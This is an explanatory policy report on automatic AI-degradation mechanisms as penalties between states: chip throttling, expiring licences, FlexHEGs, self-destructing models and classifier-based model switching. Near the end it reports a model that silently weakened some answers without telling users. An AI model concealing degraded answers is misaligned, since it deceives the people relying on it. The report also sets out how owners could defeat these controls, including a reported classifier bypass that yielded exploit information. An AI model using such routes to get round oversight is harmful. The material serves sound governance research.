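Extra chips restore total output more easily than speed on a single task. During decode, each fragment has to wait for the previous one, so five slow chips can write five reports in the time one takes to write one, but they can't easily write one report five times as fast. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed budget among several independent attempts worked best on stand-alone questions and worst on tasks where the model had to act step by step in a computer system. An attack on a network is probably closer to the second kind. Throttling might therefore hamper an AI system that has to react to a defender in real time more than one that sifts satellite images, which can be divided among thousands of chips.

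Better software would also weaken a limit that has to last for years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that improved algorithms make it about three times cheaper each year to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, about 18 months of progress would offset a fivefold slowdown. This hardly affects a penalty meant to disrupt a war lasting weeks, but a permanent throttle, like a cap on training computation, would therefore need regular tightening.

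States could account for large chip stocks by limiting a country's total processing speed, rather than the speed of each chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, lists processing speed as one of the quantities an agreement could restrict. Suppose the limit after a trigger is the equivalent of 2,000 full-speed chips, and the state owns 50,000. The chips would have to slow to 4 per cent of normal speed, well below the fifth that the Princeton limiters reach. The state could instead throttle 10,000 chips to a fifth of normal speed and shut down the other 40,000. Ansari also describes a licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND that would reduce unlicensed chips to 1 per cent of their performance.

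### When the owner is the one to be bound

The Princeton design allows for a malicious user with physical possession of the chip, but Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the circuits inside it. They also assume that some reliable detector will trigger the throttling. Both assumptions are reasonable if the chip's owner wants the mechanism to work, but in a commitment between states, the owner may want it to fail.

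If the United States made the promise, most of the chips would come from American designers, and the government could order them to include a secret way to reset the limiter. The study's tests would not detect this, because they all concern how a genuine limiter behaves.

The owner also writes the software, and could rewrite it to work around the limiters. Ma and Forzani argue that this would recover little speed, because the programs they tested already adapt to the hardware and the throttled part soon becomes the bottleneck. That is plausible, but they did not have a team try to defeat the limiters. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining also held at first, but miners gradually recovered the lost speed. A state could also prepare by training small models for particular military jobs. In the Princeton study, a switch to a weaker model counts as a success for the limiters, but an attacker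 might need only a small model that does one job well.

Sparing non-AI work would make a false trigger less harmful to civilians, which should make the mechanism easier to accept. But it would also spare conventional military computing, such as weapons simulations or missile trajectory calculations. The penalty would fall almost entirely on AI, so it would deter only a state whose plans or economy depended on AI.

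A more basic weakness is that the owner decides when to attack, and its chips run at full speed until the mechanism detects the attack. The owner could use AI beforehand to design weapons, find flaws in an enemy's software and plan the whole operation. Throttling would then affect only the work that has to happen during the fighting, such as adapting to the enemy's response. If the plan needed little of that work, the slowdown would come too late to stop the attack.

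*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a module that could receive the command to slow down as a 64-byte message from a trusted outside monitor. The chip checks the message against a secret key and uses a counter to reject old messages that someone has recorded and sent again. The check takes about 1,376 cycles, or one microsecond at the A100's speed. Forzani implemented and tested the module in circuit descriptions of two GPU designs.

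This arrangement works if the monitor can always reach the chip. Ma and Forzani recognise that a model or a user may try to intercept or block the message. An owner could do so much more easily, because it controls the building and every cable that enters it. A chip that slows down only when ordered to will keep running at full speed if the order never arrives. To bind its owner, the chip would have to slow down unless it kept receiving permission to run at full speed.

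## How could a chip stop working unless permission is renewed?

A chip with a dead-man's switch stops unless it keeps receiving permission to continue, so its owner can't keep it running by blocking messages. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips in unknown places. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls expiring permission the only reliable remote off-switch.

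Between states, a dead-man's switch has the further advantage that it can work even if a disarming first strike kills the officials who would have ordered the attacker's chips to stop. If those chips need regular signatures from the victim, they will stop working when the strike leaves the victim unable to sign, without anyone having to act. The attacker could avoid this only if it captured the victim's signing key or if other parties could sign in the victim's place.

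### One licence, step by step

Petrie's design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block works independently and controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. It repeats the following cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the operation it controls is unavailable.
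2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce. Other circuits send this to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves further use, it signs the number with a secret key. The signature serves as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature using a public key built into its circuitry. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so the block holds no secret that a thief could extract.
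5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip, and the chip can no longer calculate correctly.

The random number stops the owner from reusing a licence. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and each block used two licences a day, they would use about 36 trillion licences in five years. Even then, the chance that a new number would match an old one is about one in 10²⁵.

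The blocks would take up little space on the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates (about 36,000 transistors), and Petrie estimates that a whole block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

A bigger drawback for a military user is that every renewal sends data out of the building. Petrie puts the amount at about 10 kilobytes and recognises that it may worry operators of data centres with no outside connection, since someone could hide secrets among the random numbers. Petrie also describes a block that numbers its licences in order rather than randomly. An authoriser with good records might then be able to work out the next number without receiving anything from the chip, but the block would need permanent memory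 that nobody could rewrite.

### Why one chip needs thousands of blocks

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once, but on a chip with thousands of blocks, the attacker has to disable most or all of them without damaging the circuits around them. Suppose all 10,000 blocks on a chip must be disabled, and each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and ruining the chip. Only about one chip in 22,000 would survive.

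The attempts would not be independent if every block shared the same flaw. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that should resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography. Designers would also have to make sure that no useful path through the chip bypassed the blocks.

Petrie aims to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret non-state project with a budget of around a billion dollars. A government openly unlocking its own chips is a harder case, which the paper calls its "ambitious" threat model. A commitment between states has to handle that harder case. The government might even have helped to design the chips, and adding more blocks doesn't protect against someone who holds the signing key.

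### Offline licensing

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed an earlier design that changed a chip's firmware, the built-in code that controls its hardware, and needed no new circuits. The licence was a small signed file that named one chip and allowed it a certain number of clock cycles. The chip recorded the licence as used, counted down the cycles and stopped when they ran out. In Petrie's example, a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles would last an A100 about eight days.

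Petrie estimated that a basic version would take three months to develop and a more robust version would take six. It would probably be simpler than Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining, because the chip wouldn't need to recognise what work it was doing. But firmware offers weaker protection against physical attacks. Petrie thought such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, but this is less reassuring when the attacker is a state with its own laboratories than when it is a smuggler.

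The owner might also save up licences before a war. The embedded blocks make this harder because each licence fits only one random number, but their allowance measures work done rather than time passed. Suppose a chip received a full week's allowance every week for ten weeks and did only a tenth of the work. It would enter the war with nine weeks of unused allowance, unless the design capped the allowance or the chip lost power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests usage reports as a partial remedy. A secure clock would be a stronger one because a licence could then expire on a fixed date, regardless of how much the chip had been used.

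### A processor that enforces rules

A FlexHEG can include such a clock. Its guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect the data going in and out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If sensors detect tampering, the device wipes its secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can trigger that response remotely.

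A security block checks only whether someone has recently authorised the chip, while a guarantee processor can also apply rules to the chip's work, such as a cap on training computation. To enforce a cap across many chips, each processor keeps a log of how many operations each chip has contributed and attaches it to any results it passes on. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would count its own work twice and get 5,000. Because the log lists each chip's operations separately, A gets the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

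An owner could try to get around the cap by stopping training at the limit and feeding the half-trained model back in as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest holding back unexplained data for about three months. With that delay, reaching ten times a cap of 10²⁶ operations would take ten training runs and more than two years.

Petrie and colleagues also describe "binding commitments", which are close to what a state would need to limit itself. The owner accepts a rule for a fixed period and cannot cancel it, and the device can prove to others that the rule is in force. If states agreed to renew these commitments well before they expired, a failure to renew would give rivals some warning.

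| | Firmware licensing | Embedded blocks | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it adds | Code | Thousands of small circuits | A processor and a sealed enclosure |
| What it checks | Licences | Licences | Licences and the work itself |
| Main strength | Could reach existing chips | No single point to attack | Rules can change as AI does |
| Main weakness | Physical attack | No sealed boundary around the blocks | One processor is a single point of failure |

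Ansari finds the enclosed processor easier to protect physically than blocks scattered across a chip, but notes that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

### How close the designs are to working

In April 2026, Ansari rated embedded off-switches and FlexHEGs as needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely.

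Petrie and Aarne reach a similar figure for FlexHEGs built into new chips. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unachievable for built-in hardware.

Adding parts to existing servers would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne sketch a programme costing $10 million to $100 million that would put the guarantee processor in the network card, and they think a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years. However, such an enclosure would only reveal a break-in. To enforce a promise about future use, the device would have to disable the chip before the intruder could remove the restriction.

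Some of the components exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use, and IBM sells sealed cryptographic processors with the highest rating under an American security standard. But AI chips give off much more heat, which makes them harder to seal. Intel has sold a product that unlocks processor features by licence, so there is commercial precedent for such licensing. However, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that makers of AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

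Development continues, mostly outside the big chip companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's undated profile *James Petrie* lists off-switches for AI chips among Petrie's current projects at the non-profit Future of Life Institute. TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, advertised for engineers in a LessWrong post by jonathan h. But building the mechanism into the chip would require the cooperation of chip designers such as NVIDIA, which opposes kill switches, or a law compelling them to add it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) still described chips that need a licence to run as a proposal, which it traced to a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security.

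Another approach does not need a processor that both sides trust. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand the matching data. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The fingerprints would help to expose a broken promise, but they would not stop any chips from working.

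### Who would sign the licences

Petrie leaves open who should authorise the chips, but mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement. The choice determines whether licensing amounts to a commitment. If the owner's government holds the only key, it can license its own chips during a war that it started, whereas a rival with the only key could switch them off whenever it likes.

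Requiring a quorum divides this power among several signers. Each signer keeps its own secret key, and the chip accepts a licence once enough of them have signed. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for this check, which ignores unknown signers, counts each approved signer only once, and stops when it reaches the required number.

That number matters as much as the list of signers. A group of seven signers might include the owner and an ally, the rival and an ally, and three neutral states.

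| Signatures needed | Who can renew the owner's licences | Who can stop the owner's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Two | The owner and its ally | Six of the seven signers |
| Four | The owner's side with two neutrals | The rival's side with two neutrals |
| Six | The owner's side with all three neutrals and one of the rival's side | The rival and its ally |

If renewal requires only two signatures, the owner has promised nothing, while requiring six makes the owner depend on its rival's goodwill. Requiring four lets the neutral states decide, provided that both sides believe those states are neutral and will stay neutral. But the owner could then destroy the rival's government and still get four signatures, so a strike would not cut off its own permission. It would do so only if the rival's signature were compulsory.

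Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several major states grant a licence, so that disabling a chip would require all of them to agree. This protects well against abuse, but it would not bind any of these states, since each could license itself.

No prototype of this shared control exists. Ansari rates the closest proposal as speculative. It would require several governments to sign before a large training run could begin. Its unsolved problems include how to choose the signers and what to do when one doesn't respond.

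### What happens when licences stop

Withholding licences would reduce a state's computing power gradually if the licences expired at different times. Suppose a state has 70,000 chips with week-long licences that expire evenly through the week. Once the signers stop renewing, 10,000 chips shut down each day. Over that week, the chips do as much work as all 70,000 would do in three and a half days. If all the licences expired together, the state could attack just after a renewal and have all 70,000 chips for seven days.

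Even staggered licences would do little against a fast attack. Six hours after the last renewal, fewer than 4 per cent of the chips would have stopped. Licences lasting an hour would stop the chips sooner, but an hour's break in communications could shut down every chip. Petrie therefore prefers licences that last for days, which would leave time to send new ones by satellite or carry them in on a storage device.

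The signers could also respond in stages, for example by granting half the usual allowance while they investigated a suspicious event. Instead of stopping the chip completely, an expired licence could activate throttling circuits or leave the chip with a "baseline ruleset". Under a baseline, Aarne and Petrie would still allow small groups of chips to run freely, and Petrie and colleagues would also allow workloads that the authorities had approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a dispute between governments.

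The baseline has to be irrevocable to protect anyone, so if it contained a loophole, nobody could force the owner to install a correction. Setting its level is also difficult, because a generous baseline would weaken the penalty and a very low one would be little better than a shutdown.

### Fixed rules and mutual vetoes

Licences let the signers decide each case as it arises. States could instead agree on rules in advance and have the chips enforce them. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a few major states or blocs must all sign any new rules. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, so that nobody can keep using an old version. If these states or blocs cannot agree on a replacement, a majority of them can extend the current rules.

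Under a mutual veto, an extension would also need every approver's signature. Both arrangements prevent a state from changing the rules alone, but they have different results when one state refuses to sign.

| | Rules that a majority can extend | Mutual veto |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the rules | All approvers sign | All approvers sign |
| Extending the current rules | A majority signs | All approvers sign |
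| If one approver refuses everything | Chips keep running under the current rules | Chips stop when the rules expire |

A majority extension works for limits that a chip can check by itself, such as a cap on training computation. It works badly for a promise not to launch a first strike, because no chip can detect one. An approver could use a mutual veto to punish any act it objected to, including an attack nobody had foreseen. But if the same rules governed everyone's chips, the objector would shut down its own chips along with the attacker's. Licences for individual chips would let the signers punish only the attacker, but would also let them make demands of a state that had done nothing wrong.

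A veto becomes more dangerous if one state secretly finds a way around the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie warn that it could then refuse to sign, which would disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running. Letting a majority extend the rules prevents this, but if there are only three approvers, two can make demands of the third by threatening to let the rules expire. If the agreement allowed a single approver to extend the rules, a state could agree to stricter ones and then quietly extend the old ones in its own data centres. One remedy is to keep the signing keys inside guarantee processors that number everything they sign, so that an approver could not issue two conflicting documents. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

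Binding rules also slow the response to cheating, because if one state escapes them, the others stay bound until they find a way out too. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verified compliance would probably be more stable, partly because the other states could abandon it as soon as they detected a breach. A state that makes its own chips can also leave any of these arrangements gradually by building new chips without the mechanism.

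### Which decisions people still make

In a licensing system, the countdown and the halt are automatic. People still choose the signers, decide whether an attack has broken the promise, sign or refuse to sign each renewal, and negotiate any change to the rules. Unlike chips with an ordinary kill switch, these chips stop if people do nothing, so somebody has to keep renewing their permission to run in normal times.

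In the original idea for FlexHEGs, from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple, the devices would enforce agreed rules by themselves, without reporting to any authority. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could probably not do this, partly because a chip cannot detect what its user intends. It runs the same computations to find flaws in a computer system whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them.

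States could automate the signing instead. A computer might issue licences every day unless an agreed set of sensors detected a first strike. That would remove the human decision in a crisis, but the penalty would depend on sensors that either side might spoof, and both sides would want to control the computer.

Human signers can weigh evidence that no sensor could interpret, but they can also be coerced. A state that had just disarmed its main rival could threaten the neutral governments whose signatures it needed. If they gave in, every chip would receive a valid licence and the attacker would face no penalty.

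## Can an AI model be built to lose ability by itself?

A mechanism that reduces capability can be built into the AI model instead of the chip. A developer can train a model so that retraining it for harmful tasks ruins its general ability. A milder option is for an online service to pass dangerous requests to a weaker model. Researchers and companies developed both methods to stop outsiders from misusing a model, not to reassure a rival state.

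### The first self-destructing models

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Someone who obtains the weights can continue the training with new examples, which is called fine-tuning and costs far less than building a model from scratch. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) argued that existing safeguards did little to prevent fine-tuning. Users could remove the safety filter from an openly available image generator by deleting a few lines of code, and the weights of Meta's Llama model had leaked online even though Meta restricted access.

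Henderson and colleagues proposed "task blocking", which makes harmful fine-tuning require so much data or computation that an adversary would rather start from scratch. They tested it on a small language model, trying to keep the model good at identifying people's professions from text while making it hard to fine-tune to identify their gender. The method largely succeeded. It depended on simulating the adversary's fine-tuning during training, and simpler methods without this simulation did not greatly increase the data or computation the adversary needed.

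These models were slow to learn the forbidden task but did not destroy themselves, despite their name. A more forceful attacker could still teach them the task. Later researchers tried to make such an attack damage everything else the model could do.

### How SEAM ties harm to damage

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, the most fully documented of these later methods. SEAM was a response to how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safety training. In one earlier experiment, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed its safety training for less than $0.20.

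Training repeatedly calculates a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error fastest, and takes a small step in the opposite direction. SEAM compares two gradients, one from harmful questions paired with harmful answers and one from ordinary questions paired with useful answers. It adjusts the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that a step that improves harmful answers also makes ordinary answers worse.

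The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures how closely their directions match, from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). If an attacker takes a small step of length s, the error on ordinary tasks changes by about −s × G × cosine, where G is the length of the ordinary gradient. With a cosine of −0.5, the error rises by about half of s × G, which is half as much as if the attacker had used the step to deliberately train the model to fail at ordinary tasks. The formula holds only close to the starting point, so an experiment is needed to show whether the damage builds up over hundreds of steps.

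SEAM's training objective adds together three terms. Wang and colleagues removed each in turn to see what it contributed:

- The coupling term is the cosine itself, which training pushes down. Without it, an attack left the model's general ability largely intact.
- An unlearning term makes the model worse at harmful answers to begin with, so an attacker has to take more steps and does more damage on the way. Without it, the damage was smaller.
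- A preservation term teaches the model to refuse harmful requests politely, using refusals written by GPT-4o. Without it, the model was close to guessing at random before anyone attacked it.

### Scores before and after an attack

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on five open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Their standard attack fine-tuned a model on 1,000 harmful examples. They made the attack stronger by moving the weights further in each training step, up to ten times as far as in the weakest attack.

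The table shows the average results for Llama 2 over 20 repetitions. Harmfulness is a classifier's rating of the model's answers to harmful questions. Ability is the average score on four sets of general test questions, where guessing would get about 25 per cent.

| Attack | Ordinary model: harmfulness | Ordinary model: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 52% | 5% | 51% |
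| Weakest | 47% | 52% | 3% | 48% |
| Weak | 78% | 51% | 3% | 43% |
| Medium | 80% | 50% | 6% | 39% |
| Strong | 79% | 50% | 0% | 26% |
| Strongest | 80% | 50% | 0% | 27% |

Attacking the ordinary model made it harmful but took away almost none of its ability. The SEAM model still refused harmful requests after a weak attack, and after a strong one it produced strings of disconnected words. Wang and colleagues then tried to repair a ruined model with 10,000 new examples and 50 times the computation of the original attack. Its ability rose from 24.5 to at most 25.8 per cent.

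The trap also seems to have few false triggers. Fine-tuning the model on harmless tasks worked about as well as fine-tuning an ordinary model, and 2,000 sensitive but harmless questions, of the kind that might confuse a crude filter, did not damage it.

The results are less clear-cut for other models. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model ends up above 10 per cent on harmfulness and above 30 per cent on ability. None of their main attacks on Llama 2 met that standard, but one attack on each of two Llama 3 models did, leaving the smaller model with 17.5 per cent harmfulness and 40.4 per cent ability. That is still far less harmful than an unprotected model, which reached about 77 per cent. A different type of attack, which does not use fine-tuning, succeeded 98 per cent of the time against SEAM and 99 per cent against the ordinary model. Extra training in varied refusals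 cut the attack's success rate against SEAM to 36 per cent.

Wang and colleagues lacked the computing power to test very large models, so their work doesn't show whether the trap would hold in the kind of model a government might use in a war.

### Other traps, and independent tests

Three related methods differ mainly in what they make collapse. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the model lose language altogether if it is fine-tuned for harm. During training, the researchers calculate what the weights would be after one step of harmful fine-tuning, and arrange for the model with those weights to repeat a single word, such as "error", whatever anyone asks it. They chose total collapse because models that had lost only the harmful knowledge could relearn it, and after about 400 steps of harmful fine-tuning were no safer than unprotected models.

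*SDD* (2025) trains a model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text. Malicious fine-tuning then markedly reduces the model's general ability. *Token Buncher* (2025) defends against attackers who use reinforcement learning to retrain a model for harmful purposes. It makes the model almost certain of its reply to a harmful question, so the attacker has few different attempts to reward. If the attacker persists, added noise makes the model's abilities collapse.

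These are the developers' own results, and independent tests in 2026 were much less favourable. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences of this general type were largely unsuccessful. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined SEAM and an older defence, TAR, and found that simple attacks worked against both. The attackers in these studies had ordinary research budgets, far smaller than a state's.

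### Services that switch to a weaker model

Companies already use a different kind of automatic degradation in their online services. The strong model keeps its full ability, but a separate detector controls which requests it may answer.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into another model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. The rules have since changed, and according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the triggers now include offensive hacking techniques, many biology questions with both peaceful and dangerous uses, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI. The classifiers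 check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch.

OpenAI has used several versions. The table compares them with Anthropic's, drawing on three OpenAI sources: *Cyber Safety*, *Cybersecurity checks* and a help page on GPT-5.6.

| Service | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 | A flagged request | A weaker Claude model answers |
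| GPT-5.3-Codex | Signs of suspicious cyber activity | GPT-5.2 answers |
| GPT-5.6 | A flagged request or many recent ones | The answer waits for further checks, and the user may choose a weaker model |
| OpenAI's specialist cyber models | Suspicious activity above a threshold | The user or the whole organisation temporarily loses access |

A trigger that counts suspicious activity over time is closer to what a commitment between states would need, because an attack on a country's networks would involve many requests that might each look innocent. Such a trigger also affects more requests when it is wrong. After many risky requests, for example, GPT-5.6 may run extra checks on everything a user asks, including questions unrelated to hacking or biology.

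### How often the switch errs

Neither company has published the share of switches that are mistakes. At launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, which includes both correct and false triggers. OpenAI expected a "very small portion" of traffic to be affected. These are averages, and the rate varies widely between users. Anthropic tells people who do routine cybersecurity work to expect frequent switching, and does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research.

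Some of the known mistakes are crude. In June, the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand over to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false triggers. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer work. The two models have identical weights, but Fable has stronger safeguards, and it scored lower because its cyber safeguards interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

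Many of these errors are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If two states had to agree on such a margin, the state that owns the model would want a smaller one than its rival would, because the blocked requests would interrupt its own work.

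Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past the classifiers, despite their large margin, and obtained a list of software flaws and a demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding.

Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models could identify the same flaws. This made the incident less worrying, but it also suggests that switching a user to a weaker model is a limited penalty. The user loses only the difference in ability between the two models, and for some offensive tasks there may be no difference.

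### Why the owner can escape

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker has the finished model but not an earlier copy without the trap. The state that trained the model would have both. It could fine-tune the unprotected copy for war while showing others the trapped one. It could also train a new model, which would take longer but would work even if the state had deleted every unprotected copy.

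Backups also weaken the penalty. A ruined chip is expensive to replace, but copying a file costs almost nothing, so an owner that triggered the degradation could delete the damaged model and load a fresh copy. The penalty m in the earlier game would then be close to zero. Henderson and colleagues' original aim, to make misuse as costly as starting from scratch, also assumes an adversary who has not already built a model from scratch.

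The trap also has the wrong trigger, because it responds to fine-tuning and a first strike might need none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and an owner can use skills like these without changing the model's weights. The trap's designers would also need realistic examples of military fine-tuning to make the trap respond to it, and neither government would want to hand those over.

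A switching service looks at how people use the model, so its trigger is more relevant, but its owner can turn it off. Anthropic already offers the same underlying model with and without strong safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which lacks Fable's strong safeguards. There are good reasons for this, since defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. But a foreign government would notice that the US government has had a say in who gets access. In June 2026, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the US government approved it. The foreign government might see the safeguards as a limit on everyone except the state it has most reason to fear.

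Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model's answers have been deliberately weakened. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at first weakened its answers to some questions about developing advanced AI without telling the user, and that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and promised to switch visibly to Opus 4.8 instead, in statements quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Users knew about the hidden version only because Anthropic had disclosed it. A rival would instead worry that a government had announced a limit and then quietly removed it.

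### What the methods could still contribute

Model-level mechanisms could help with a narrower promise. Two rivals might both worry that a third country or a terrorist group will steal or download a powerful model. If such a mechanism made misuse harder, each rival could worry a little less about models the other released or failed to guard. This would reassure them about each other's carelessness but not about aggression, and given the independent tests of 2026, it would not reassure them much.

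Classifiers might contribute more because, unlike chips, they can analyze a user's request. Like throttling, switching to a weaker model would do less damage than a shutdown if triggered by mistake.

However, the purpose of a request is not always clear from its text. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. One of them, "high-risk dual use", covers work such as breaking into a network, which security professionals do every day with the owner's permission. Anthropic says the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authority. It blocks the whole group on Fable 5 until it has better ways to identify trustworthy users. The problem would be worse for a classifier monitoring a government's requests, because they would all come from authorised users, who could describe an attack as a defensive exercise.

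To bind its owner, a classifier would therefore have to run where the owner could not alter it, perhaps on the kind of guarantee processor described earlier. The processor would also have to reject any model not on an agreed list. The hardware would then enforce the promise, using the classifier as one of its sensors. The rival would still need evidence that the state was not running an unrestricted model on other chips.

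## How could a rival check that the mechanism works and covers everything?

Before relying on an automatic degradation mechanism, a rival has to believe that every system the owner has declared contains a working mechanism and that the owner has no important secret systems. Patell and Guest take this distinction from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for which Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts about how states could check each other's large-scale use of AI chips.

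A rival needs good reason to believe both that the mechanism works and that it covers everything, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are less likely to detect. If inspectors would catch altered chips 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time, the state would build the data centre, and the whole system of checks would be only 30 per cent effective.

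A mechanism that can stop a chip altogether needs fewer checks than most agreements on AI, because the rival has to confirm that the chip would stop but doesn't need to know what it is working on. To enforce a rule about which models a state may train, inspectors usually have to find out what its chips have been doing.

### Agreeing on a design

The quickest approach would be to adapt security features that chip companies already sell, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that these would satisfy a rival government. Companies design them to counter commercial threats and rush their chips to market, and buyers can rarely judge how secure a chip is. Open-source designs, such as the OpenTitan security chip, are better because anyone can examine them. But even a published design can contain a deliberate flaw. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a public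 standard for generating random numbers.

Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rivals design the most sensitive parts together, from scratch, and justify each choice to one another. A feature that one side could not explain would look suspicious. This matters most for the sealed enclosure around the chip. Engineers can often prove mathematically that software or a processor's logic does what it should, but they have no comparable way to prove that nobody can open the enclosure undetected.

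Rivals that couldn't work so closely might each supply a part. Every device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. To keep a chip running after a trigger, the owner would have to corrupt its rival's processor as well as its own. The blocs could also put one enclosure inside another. Aarne and Petrie think the extra overhead would be bearable, even if the total doubled from, say, 5 to 10 per cent. However, both sides would still have to trust the protection around the part that compared the outputs, and either bloc could lock the chip by making its own processor give a different output.

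Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. This suits a commitment because the rival has a strong incentive to make an enclosure that the owner can't open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend the idea to the processors, since a rival that designed them could build in a secret way to restrict the owner's chips.

### From the factory to the data centre

The rival also needs to know that factories are building the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose several safeguards:

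- Manufacturing machines would make only the approved guarantee processor unless an international body authorised a change.
- Representatives of each major bloc would watch production in person and through cameras.
- Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and chance would decide which chips went to which testing facility.
- Tamper-evident packaging would show whether anyone had opened a shipment on its way between facilities.
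- Each customer would receive a random selection of finished devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a batch they had altered.

Random selection would be less useful for a commitment between states than for ordinary trade, because it keeps altered chips away from a dishonest buyer only if the factory has other customers. If the United States bought a factory's entire output, it would get every altered chip. Random selection would help if the rival bought from the same factory, because some of the altered chips would go to the rival's laboratories.

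Inspectors would also take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. They would feed these devices unusual inputs to see whether any misbehaved, try to break into them to check that they disabled themselves, and image the circuits in enough detail to compare them with the design.

The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of devices sampled and n is the number of altered chips. With p at one in 1,000, each altered chip has a 99.9 per cent chance of not being sampled, and the cheating goes unnoticed only if none of them are sampled. In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie mislabel this formula as the chance of sampling no altered chips, but their result of 63 per cent for 1,000 altered chips is correct.

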